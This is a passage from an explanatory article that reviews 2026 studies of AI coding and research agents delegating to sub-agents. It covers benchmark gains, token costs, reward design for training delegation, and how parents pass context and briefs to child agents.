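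Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models on the web research benchmark. In all three model families, a centralized arrangement did better with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents than with the reverse. This is a reason to be careful about giving sub-agents a cheaper model when their work is difficult.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized agents by 7.8, hybrid agents by 5.1 and centralized agents by 4.4. The first figure does not mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

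Kim and colleagues used the tokens in the runs' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They also define a separate ratio that compares how often a system fails with how often a single agent does, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the paper's average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for the centralized arrangement was almost exactly 1.

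Nothing compared the independent agents' answers, so a mistake by one went straight into the final output. An orchestrator that checks results can catch some of those mistakes, but here this only brought the average back to a single agent's level. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties of the arrangements, error amplification had no clear separate effect on performance.

### The 45% rule and a reply

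Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents is likely to make results worse if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. The rule correctly predicted whether the best multi-agent arrangement would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, all of them on bug fixing or command-line jobs.

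The exact threshold is less certain than that record suggests. It is the estimated effect of the number of agents divided by another estimated effect. The first estimate was not distinguishable from zero, and the second lost significance once the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Each of the 16 combinations also used only 20 tasks, so individual scores could easily be off by 20 points.

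Kim and Liu wrote in January that their model picks the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". In the later version, they limit this claim to unseen combinations on the same benchmarks and acknowledge that predicting success rates on a new kind of task is difficult.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, with another model playing the customer. They published their plan before running the experiment. In their multi-agent version, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. They limited the total tokens the system could write, based on what a single agent had used.

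The multi-agent version did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the mechanical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the multi-agent version lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, it at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

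A design flaw probably contributed to these losses. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it followed the orders exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. Their results show that delegation can fail to help even when the single agent is weak. The benefit of delegation may still shrink as the single agent improves, since their estimate of that trend was too uncertain to rule this out.

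Customer service is poorly suited to division because only one agent can talk to the customer, and each reply can change what the others should do.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, offer a mathematical explanation for why extra agents sometimes stop helping. In their analysis, agents lose information when they shorten their findings into messages, and copies of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. The parent agent must also fit all the messages into its context window. A 200,000-token window can hold at most 100 messages of 2,000 tokens each, even with nothing else in it.

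Adding layers of agents gets around that limit, but each layer loses more information. Liu and colleagues prove that a weak but useful signal either grows from layer to layer or fades until the answer is no better than chance, depending on message quality and the mistakes agents share. They tested the proof's predictions in simulations. Because the proof is about agents that vote on the same yes-or-no question, it applies better to repeated checks of one result than to a job where each sub-agent does something different.

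### Training a model to divide work

A developer can write rules about when to delegate, but a model can also learn this from experience. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to decide when to delegate using parallel-agent reinforcement learning, a method described in *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely.

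When a team of agents gets a wrong answer, no one can tell from the final result whether the parent divided the job badly or a child did poor work. The Kimi Team avoided part of this problem by training only the parent. The children ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the parent treated their reports like the output of any other tool. Training began with small models as children and later moved to larger ones.

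The reward has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance part depends on how well the system solved the task. Used alone, it can lead to what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, where the parent stops using children and does everything itself. The parallel part counters this by rewarding the parent for starting children. Because the parent could then earn rewards by starting lots of children with nothing useful to do, the finish part rewards subtasks that children complete. The Kimi Team reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the reward for solving the task.

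They also limited the length of a run by counting critical steps, which are the parent's steps plus, at each stage, the steps of the slowest child. Suppose the parent takes one step to start three children, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. That stage has 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 steps altogether. Splitting the 30-step job evenly between two children would reduce the stage to 16 critical steps, but splitting the 12-step job would leave it at 31 because the slowest child would still take 30 steps.

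Counting this way rewards an even division of work, but extra sub-agents add nothing to the count as long as they aren't the slowest. The Kimi Team also favoured delegation by designing training tasks that a single agent, working through them in order, would struggle to finish within the limits. A model trained like this should learn to save time, but it is much less likely to learn which delegations waste money.

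According to Kimi's launch post, the resulting system can run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many facts from the web, the system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the same model working alone, and reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster.

On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, the score rose from 60.6% with a single agent to 78.4% with sub-agents. But that single agent couldn't manage a full context. It scored 74.9% when it could discard old history and continue, so most of the apparent gain could come from managing context rather than dividing the work. The Kimi Team reports that its sub-agents still beat this method with fewer critical steps. These comparisons also don't show how much training contributed, because they compare the trained system with a single agent rather than an untrained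 parent that has the same delegation tools.

### Charging for delegation

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) made cost part of the reward. Their system uses a small model with seven billion parameters to direct nine commercial models, whose prices differ by a factor of more than 100. At each turn, the small model either gives a final answer or writes a plan with one or more subtasks. For each subtask, it chooses a model and a type of action, such as reasoning, reading a document or running code. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel.

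To train the small model, Cui and colleagues first had it imitate 61,201 runs in which a stronger model solved a problem that the untrained version had failed. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that both models had failed. A correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on how much the run cost compared with other recent runs. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, and only if the plan is in a valid format. The small model therefore can't score well with cheap wrong answers, but it earns more for a correct answer if it divides the work only as much as necessary. During reinforcement learning, the commercial models had anonymous labels that changed from task to task, so the small model couldn't rely on their names.

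Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% on 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing agent-workflow system, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. Much of this advantage could come from sending easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to good models, without dividing any of them. Many of the benchmarks also consist of mathematics or knowledge questions that a worker may answer in a single model call. The result is good evidence for choosing models carefully, but weaker evidence that the system has learned when to start a full sub-agent.

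Even with a good reward, it's hard to learn whether a particular delegation helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, explains that once a parent has started a child, the run contains no record of what would have happened otherwise. Finding out requires comparing runs that start from the same point in the same job, with some delegating and others carrying on alone. Comparing just any runs with and without children isn't enough, because parents may delegate more often on harder tasks. The Kimi Team had to reward delegation early in training, perhaps because a parent that never starts a child leaves nothing to compare.

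A team that uses sub-agents can make the same comparison on a small scale. It can save a job's state when the parent agent is about to delegate, run the job from there several times with delegation and several times without, and compare the results and the cost.

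## Weighing the gain from sub-agents against their cost

The most direct way to measure the benefit of sub-agents is to run the same product on the same tasks with and without them. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, did this with Codex on tasks big enough to give sub-agents plenty to do. Thirty tasks come from NL2Repo, a benchmark for writing libraries. Another thirty come from ProgramBench, which gives the agent a program's documentation and a working copy to run, and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. Both benchmarks score the result with hidden tests, so the agent has to judge for itself when it has finished.

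In one setup, an agent worked alone. In the other, a sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate "when useful" and to choose how many sub-agents to start. Each run ended when the agent declared the job done, or after four hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent delegated on every task, typically to between seven and ten sub-agents.

### A few points for about three times the money

| Benchmark and model | Tests passed alone | Cost alone | Tests passed with sub-agents | Cost with sub-agents |
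|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | $3.02 | 70.6% | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | $5.69 | 77.4% | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | $1.77 | 71.0% | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | $5.50 | 84.2% | $14.30 |

Sub-agents added 1.2 to 4.7 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. (Lyu and colleagues priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the costs of the two newer models really compare how many tokens they used.)

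The extra cost is much more certain than the gain. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks the gain changed sign when Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison. On NL2Repo, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 8.4. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain comes from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the agent with sub-agents 87.7%. The model's median gain was only 1.5 points. Sub-agents came out ahead in all four comparisons, which is the best reason to believe in a small benefit.

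Sub-agents didn't reliably save time. They cut the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19, but ProgramBench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes with or without them. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules that sub-agents write in parallel can start passing early. After five minutes, runs with sub-agents had passed 47.2% of those tests, compared with 16.9% for single-agent runs. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has connected the modules.

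At equal cost, the single agent did better. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, it was ahead at every budget up to about $23.

### What the sub-agents were doing

On ProgramBench the gain was larger on hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked more closely at sixteen of them. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 56.4% of the tests alone and 8.8 percentage points more with sub-agents. The sub-agents wrote almost none of the program. In a set of runs on the thirty random tasks, the main agents started 331 sub-agents, and only two wrote code for the finished product. The user paid mostly for the others to run the original program, note what it did and report back to the main agent, which wrote the code.

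Single agents did too little of this testing. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On `gittype`, a typing-practice program, the agent mixed error messages with ordinary output when it compared the two programs, so it never noticed that its own version sent errors to the wrong place. Between 56 and 75 hidden tests failed for that reason alone.

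If missing checks cause the gap, telling a single agent to check more should close it. Lyu and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, telling the agent to try every command, option and input format of the original program before writing any code, record the exact results, and check its own version against them before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, compared with 8.8 points and 275% for sub-agents.

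The clearest case is `atlas`, a tool for managing database schemas.

| Model | Alone | Told to probe first | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.4% ($2.20) | 75.0% ($3.80) | 76.8% ($31.00) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70.2% ($3.50) | 72.8% ($1.60) | 79.1% ($9.70) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.2% ($4.70) | 88.4% ($5.00) | 90.5% ($11.70) |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the longer prompt produced nearly all of the improvement for about an eighth of what the sub-agents cost. But it did little for the newer models, and it didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, DeepSeek's dsh. It also needs a working program to compare against, which most projects don't have. NL2Repo doesn't supply one, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the description instead. The agent did worse with this instruction than without it on all four tasks they tried.

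### Whether newer models need sub-agents less

Across the sixteen hard tasks, the average gain from sub-agents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work for longer. When working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol ran for 67 minutes on average, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The scores for individual tasks make the trend less convincing. Four tasks, including `atlas` and `gittype`, account for most of the fall. Their average gain dropped from 21 points to 3, and the newest model working alone already passes 80% to 93% of their tests. A fifth task, `quinn`, swung from a gain of 18.4 points to a loss of 28.4 because one sub-agent wrote a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. On the remaining eleven tasks, the average gain rose from 3.4 points to 5.6. The median gain on the ten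 hard tasks in the random sample also rose with each generation, from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4. So sub-agents seem to lose their value on tasks that a single agent can nearly finish, but these scores don't show that newer models can do without them in general.

### What changes in very long runs

To keep a single agent from losing just because it stopped early, Lyu and colleagues ran three hard tasks in which they told the agent to continue each time it said it was done, for up to 20 hours alone or usually four hours with sub-agents. In the setup with sub-agents, they had previously only allowed delegation, but they now told the main agent to use up to 20 sub-agents "aggressively" and give each one its own module.

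The results depended on the task. On `delta`, which displays the differences between versions of a file, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84.0% with sub-agents at a cost of $260, while the single agent reached 75.2% at the same cost. On `lightningcss`, which processes web style sheets, the two ended about level. On `solar`, a compiler, the single agent was ahead at every budget.

One possible advantage of sub-agents is that each starts with an empty conversation. To test this effect on its own, Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours. One agent continued the work in the old conversation, while another started a new conversation every three hours with only the code and notes in the project folder. The agent with new conversations made faster progress in the first hour on all three tasks, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the final scores were close in most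 cases.

The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on `delta`. In its first hour, the agent with the old conversation compared its program with the original 55 times, and 52 of those comparisons were about how it coloured code in different languages. Only one of the 173 hidden tests it was failing involved colouring. The fresh sessions reread the manual, tried many other features, and passed 19 and 48 more tests in the same hour. Once each approach had cost $153 in total, the two chains of fresh sessions stood at 91.7% and 89.3%, the multi-agent run at 90.1%, and the old conversation at 82.5%.

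A GPT-5.6 Sol run got stuck on the same task because its goal was too narrow, not because an overfull context made the agent lose track of its work. The harness compacted the conversation 15 times, and each summary correctly recorded the case the agent was working on.

The other possible advantage is more modular code. GPT-5.6 Sol alone put all 7,728 lines of `delta` into one file, while the version with sub-agents had 22 files and simpler functions. Fresh sessions didn't close the gap between these two versions, so the structure of the code is a plausible explanation. The evidence is weaker here because Lyu and colleagues observed the structure without varying it. They gave a single agent the same instruction to split the program into modules and test each one, but this produced at most a quarter of the four-hour lead. On `lightningcss`, the single agent also wrote only one file, yet it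 did as well as the sub-agents by the end.

Dividing a program can also leave gaps between its parts. On `lua`, an interpreter for a programming language, sub-agents wrote the standard libraries and the main agent wrote the core. Two of the libraries needed the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had the job of providing it. This missing record accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

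### A wider test, with worse results on short tasks

Li and colleagues compared three products on 354 tasks, running each task once with sub-agents and once without. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Opus 5 and Kimi Code on K3. The 2,124 runs would have cost $20,780 at standard prices.

A hundred of the tasks are bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which usually need only a small change. The others are much larger. RepoZero tasks involve rewriting existing software in another language, and LoopsBench has a series of development jobs that depend on one another. The sample also includes tasks from NL2Repo and ProgramBench. The table gives the percentage of tasks fully solved, first without sub-agents and then with them. No agent fully solved a ProgramBench task, so its row gives the percentage of tests passed.

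| Benchmark (tasks) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo (26) | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench (50) | 53.5 → 58.3 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| LoopsBench (28) | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

With sub-agents, Claude Code solved 24 fewer of the short bug fixes, took 28 minutes per task instead of 17.5, and used twice as many tokens. Kimi Code solved 18 fewer. Sub-agents did better as the programs in a benchmark got larger. Averaged over the three products, the share of tests passed fell by 8.3 points on RepoZero, hardly changed on NL2Repo, and rose by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. The largest single gains are based on few tasks. For example, Claude Code's gain on LoopsBench is four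 extra tasks out of 28.

Overall, sub-agents multiplied token use by 1.41 in Claude Code, 2.36 in Kimi Code and 3.31 in Codex. The average run also took longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, sub-agents cut the time by at least a fifth in only 46.

### Where the two studies agree and clash

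Li and colleagues found that sub-agents raised the share of tests Codex passed by 4.8 points on ProgramBench and 2.6 on NL2Repo, with Codex using a little under three times as many tokens. Lyu and colleagues measured very similar gains for Codex with newer models. In the runs behind the 2.6-point gain, the share of NL2Repo tasks that Codex fully solved rose much more, from 34.6% to 57.7%, probably because sub-agents helped finish libraries that were already almost right.

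The results for Claude Code differ widely, and time limits explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues gave each ProgramBench run 40 minutes. Claude Code's runs averaged almost 39 minutes with or without sub-agents and passed under 2% of the tests, so most presumably ran out of time before producing a working program. Lyu and colleagues allowed four hours when they repeated part of their study with Claude Code and Opus 5.5, and the single agent passed 90.7% of the tests on ten ProgramBench tasks. A newer model and a different sample account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it. A short limit is a particular disadvantage for a parent agent that has to divide the work, wait and then combine the pieces, as in the `seqtk` run.

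A deadline can't fully explain the bug-fix results. Li and colleagues state no time limit for SWE-bench Verified or for the other three benchmarks, where average runs lasted from under five minutes to an hour and a half. They also found agents overwriting one another's files in failed runs.

The studies also differed in how strongly they encouraged agents to delegate. Lyu and colleagues only allowed it. On six of the ten random ProgramBench tasks, Opus 5.5 started at most two sub-agents, and the scores with and without sub-agents allowed were within 2 points of each other. On the other four, it started between 4 and 13. Three of these improved by 12.6 to 18.6 points, and the fourth was already near 100%. Over all ten tasks, the score rose from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Li and colleagues instead turned on Claude Code's ultracode setting and Kimi Code's swarm mode. With ultracode,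 Claude Code started nearly 11 sub-agents on average even for easy ProgramBench tasks. The Claude Code results of Lyu and colleagues may look so much better because a model that can decline to delegate avoids a lot of wasted work.

xAI's Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the same permission but never started a sub-agent on `delta` or `solar`. When the prompt named the tool for starting sub-agents, Grok delegated three times, each time only for exploration, with no gain.

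In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built their own team of agents and found a similar trade-off. Teams of strong agents outperformed a single agent but cost 3 to 7 times as much and usually took longer. On ProgramBench, a lead agent that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. This fits the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents were useful without writing code. But Samway and colleagues saw their largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues saw theirs on hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't reliably predict when a team will help.

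### Why the case for research looked stronger

The result that first persuaded many people to try sub-agents was far better than any of these. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks. That figure is relative, so a rise from 40% to 76% would be a 90% improvement. Anthropic didn't publish the scores themselves.

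Research suits sub-agents better than most programming does, and Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel. But it also gave another reason for the gain: sub-agents let a system use more tokens. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic reported that an ordinary agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

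Anthropic didn't report what a single agent could do with the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues did compare the two on an equal, though very small, budget, and found that an orchestrator with sub-agents gained only 0.1 points on web research. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports similarly that a team with fixed roles only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%, on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, despite using two to three times the computation.

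Anthropic's article also reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7. A newer model may therefore help more than spending money on extra tokens.

### Giving the sub-agents a cheaper model

Lyu and colleagues tried to reduce the bill by running the sub-agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose prices are about a twentieth of Sol's. The runs still cost more than runs with no sub-agents, and they scored 2.4 points lower on NL2Repo and 2.2 lower on ProgramBench. On NL2Repo, Luna's work made up just 3% of the bill, and the main agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent would have, so even free sub-agents wouldn't have saved money.

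Gu and Lin (2026) got much better results in *Delegent* by making the main agent do less. Delegent, a harness built on Claude Code, uses a relay program to send the main agent's calls to an expensive model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the sub-agents' calls to a small model on a local graphics processor. A short instruction tells the main agent to delegate finding code, reproducing bugs and running tests, but to make the code changes itself. It also asks for short reports from the sub-agents and warns that these can be wrong.

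Gu and Lin tried two small models: Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation, and MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. The costs below are the charges per task for using GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Benchmark (tasks) | GPT-6.1 Sol for everything | With Qwen3.8-27B | With MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 solved, $0.24 | 46 solved, $0.11 | 47 solved, $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 solved, $0.62 | 63 solved, $0.23 | 62 solved, $0.27 |
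| DeepSWE (50) | 29 solved, $2.11 | 29 solved, $0.70 | 30 solved, $0.71 |

Paying a provider to run Qwen would add about 10 cents to a DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the original cost. On 694 search questions, the system with Qwen got 663 right, as many as GPT-6.1 Sol did without it, while GPT-6.1 Sol's own charges fell to 41% of their previous level. These matching scores don't rule out a small loss, since a difference of two or three tasks in 50 could easily be luck. The system is also slower, with a median time of 38 minutes per DeepSWE task instead of 25.

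On the coding tasks, the first column already includes delegation, so it isn't a single-agent baseline. GPT-6.1 Sol had Claude Code's ordinary tools and used them to start sub-agents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks. Those sub-agents also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and accounted for 53% of its cost. Delegent therefore shows how to make delegation cheaper, but not whether delegating beats working alone.

The instruction saved more than the cheap model did. When Gu and Lin kept GPT-6.1 Sol for the sub-agents and added only the instruction, the cost fell to 60% and the system solved 34 DeepSWE tasks. Switching the sub-agents to Qwen lowered the cost to 33%. Without the instruction, the system with MiniCPM solved only 22 tasks. MiniCPM solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks by itself, but it can apparently find code and run tests for a stronger model, as long as the stronger model keeps the difficult work.

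How much a team would save by delegating depends on how the main model works. Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and does less routine work even without sub-agents, so delegation cut its cost only to 69% of the original. Delegation also saves more on long tasks. When GPT-6.1 Sol needed over 200 calls to do a task without Delegent, delegation cut its cost to about a quarter. On tasks that needed fewer than 25 calls, the cost fell to about 60%, and one in nine of these tasks became more expensive.

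### The price of an extra point

The figures from Lyu and colleagues give a rough price for each point that sub-agents add to the score. On the random ProgramBench tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, sub-agents added $12.63 to the cost and 1.2 points to the score, or about $10.50 a point. The same calculation gives $2.90 on NL2Repo and, for ProgramBench, $2.50 with GPT-6 Sol and $1.90 with GPT-6.1 Sol. These prices are unstable because the gains are so small. Using GPT-6.1 Sol's median gain of 1.5 points instead of its average triples the price to $5.90.

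On the sixteen hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents cost about $1.90 per point gained, while the instruction to probe the original program cost 45 cents per point. Switching from the instruction to sub-agents would add only about two points for another $13.50, or more than $6 a point.

The same money could also pay for a longer run by a single agent. Lyu and colleagues compared the two options on their three long tasks. They started with code that GPT-5.6 Sol had written alone and gave some copies to new single agents, which worked for 12 hours with a fresh conversation every three hours. Other copies went to a new main agent with sub-agents, which worked for three hours. The table gives average gains and costs.

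| Task | Single agent, 12 hours | With sub-agents, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| `delta` | 3.6 points for $208 ($58 a point) | 8.6 points for $279 ($32 a point) |
| `lightningcss` | 5.5 points for $158 ($29 a point) | 4.5 points for $340 ($76 a point) |
| `solar` | 5.1 points for $177 ($34 a point) | 6.7 points for $283 ($42 a point) |

The `delta` figure overstates the gain from the sub-agents because it leaves out a second session that ended with a program that wouldn't build. Each point also takes far more resources to gain here than on the random tasks because the original agent had already made the easy improvements.

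If we stop the sub-agents once they have spent as much as the single agent, they are 2.3 points ahead on `delta`, 2.3 behind on `lightningcss` and 0.9 ahead on `solar`. Differences this small could be due to chance. For the same money, the two approaches produced about equally good programs, but the sub-agents took less than three hours and the single agent took twelve.

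## Writing the brief and choosing what the child sees

When a parent hands over work, it has to choose what to write in the brief and how much of its own conversation to pass on. A short brief is enough if the child gets the whole conversation. Without any of it, the child depends on the brief for everything it can't look up.

### Nothing, a few turns or everything

*Codex Source Dive (III)*, a reading of Codex's source code, explains why a parent can pass on none of its conversation, the last few turns or all of it. Its example is a team moving a shop's checkout to a new billing library. One child compares the old and new interfaces, another writes tests, and a third measures speed. The child measuring speed doesn't need pages of notes on interfaces, but the one comparing interfaces may overlook what matters if it isn't told what limits the team has set on the migration.

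Barbaste and colleagues found that even when the parent passes on its whole history, Codex copies the standing instructions, the user's messages and the parent's final answers, but drops the parent's tool calls and reasoning. The child therefore sees the user's requests and the parent's conclusions from earlier turns, but not the files the parent opened. If the child starts partway through the parent's first turn, there is no final answer to copy yet, so the history may contain little more than the user's request. The brief then has to include anything the parent has discovered since that request.

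A Claude Code fork gets the parent's instructions, tools, model and full message history. An ordinary child doesn't get the parent's conversation, the notes Claude saves between sessions, or the skills the parent has already loaded. The built-in Explore and Plan agents also don't load the project's instruction file. If that file tells agents to ignore a folder of third-party code, Anthropic advises users to repeat the rule when asking Claude to delegate.

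### What the history costs

A child that starts with a long history resends it with every call, so the cost depends heavily on caching. *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings* points out that the caching discount applies only if the opening text is identical to text the provider has already processed.

Claude Code's forks meet this condition. The harness passes the parent's instructions to the fork word for word. At the nesting limit, where the tool for starting sub-agents only returns an error, a fork still keeps that tool in its list, probably because removing it would change the opening text. Codex's filtered history stops matching the parent's text at the first missing item, so a Codex child can presumably reuse the cache only up to that point.

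A child that makes 30 calls to its model reads its starting text 30 times, which comes to 60,000 tokens for a 2,000-token brief and three million for 100,000 tokens of history. The table shows what this starting text costs, leaving out everything the child adds later. The prices are from Anthropic's *Pricing* at the start of December 2026, except those for GPT-6.1 Sol, which are the ones Gu and Lin used.

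| Model | Brief, no caching | History, no caching | Brief, with caching | History, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.24 | $12.00 | $0.02 | $0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.48 | $24.00 | $0.03 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.12 | $6.00 | $0.01 | $0.30 |

For Opus 5.5, new text costs $4 per million tokens, or $5 if the provider also stores it in the cache, and cached text costs $0.20. The totals in the last column apply only if the parent's history is still in the cache and the harness copies it exactly. Cached text lasts five minutes, or an hour at a higher storage price. If the parent's history has expired, the Opus 5.5 child has to store all 100,000 tokens again, which brings its total to $1.08.

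With caching, then, the history costs 58 cents more than the brief on Opus 5.5, instead of nearly $12 more. But the fresh child also has to spend money finding things out again. Every 1,000 tokens it rereads at the start cost half a cent to process and store, plus about 0.6 cents over the 29 later calls. The fork's extra 58 cents would therefore pay for about 54,000 tokens of rereading, or somewhat less because fetching them takes extra calls. On Fable 5.2, where new text costs twice as much but cached text costs the same, the figure is about 36,000 tokens. On Opus 5.5, the figure for a child that makes only five calls is about 15,000 tokens.

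Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh child "for tasks that need the same context". By this arithmetic, that is true if the child needs a large part of the history or finishes quickly. A fork must also run on the parent's model, so the user can't save money by using a cheaper one.

A fresh child can open the same files and rerun the same tests, but it can't recover some information, such as a remark the user made an hour earlier about leaving the database alone or the parent's reason for rejecting the obvious fix.

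### Passing on a selection

A parent can also pick out the parts of its history that matter for the job. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe every agent as a combination of four things:

*agent* = (*instruction*, *context*, *tools*, *model*)

In AOrchestra, the parent agent writes an instruction and context for each child and chooses its tools and model. The instruction states the goal and what counts as success, and the context contains earlier findings that the child needs. Because the parent sets all four each time it starts a child, it doesn't need a menu of ready-made specialists. The parent can't search or edit anything itself, and can only delegate, up to ten times, or give the final answer.

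Ruan and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the child's context on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves searching the web and reading files. They kept the child's model, tools and general instructions the same. They reported average scores of 86% when children received only an instruction, 84% when they received the parent's full history, and 96% when the parent selected the context. But these averages don't match the paper's scores for GAIA's three difficulty levels, which work out at 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. By that count, context selected by the parent led by four questions out of 50, which is encouraging but could be luck.

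The system's overall results looked impressive at first. The table compares the system with the best of the other systems in the paper, all running on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | Best other system | AOrchestra |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 66.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.3% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 82.0% |

AOrchestra cost 79 cents per GAIA task, while a simple single agent cost 7 cents and scored 49.1%. The lead also shrank when Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. They measured 76.4% on GAIA for AOrchestra and 75.2% for Mini-SWE-Agent, which has no sub-agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the two scored 76% and 75%. Most of the original lead on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from how Ruan and colleagues set up the single agents. The evidence supports using the four-part description as a checklist for builders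 more than as a way to raise scores.

### What belongs in a brief

A fresh child needs to be told the question, where to look, what it may do, what to return, how to check the result, and when to stop. Soldani groups similar requirements under outcome, context, boundaries and evidence.

Gu and Lin's harness, Delegent, gives routine work to a small model. They published the first briefs that two models wrote in it for the same job, which was to add module-loading options to the interpreter of ABS, a programming language.

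| Part | GPT-6.1 Sol's brief | Claude Opus 5.5's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Inspect the module loader, cache and tests, and find what to change | Specific questions, such as how the loader resolves a path and what the cache uses as a key |
| Where to look | No locations | The project folder and the files that start the program |
| Permitted actions | Reading only | Reading only |
| What to return | At most 150 words, with paths and line numbers | At most 200 words of facts, with paths and line numbers |
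| How to check it | Nothing | Nothing |
| When to stop | Nothing | Nothing |

Sol's brief is weaker because Sol asked the child to identify the "files/functions to change" without saying what the change was, so the child had to guess. Opus asked only for facts about how the program works now, which the child could supply without knowing the plan.

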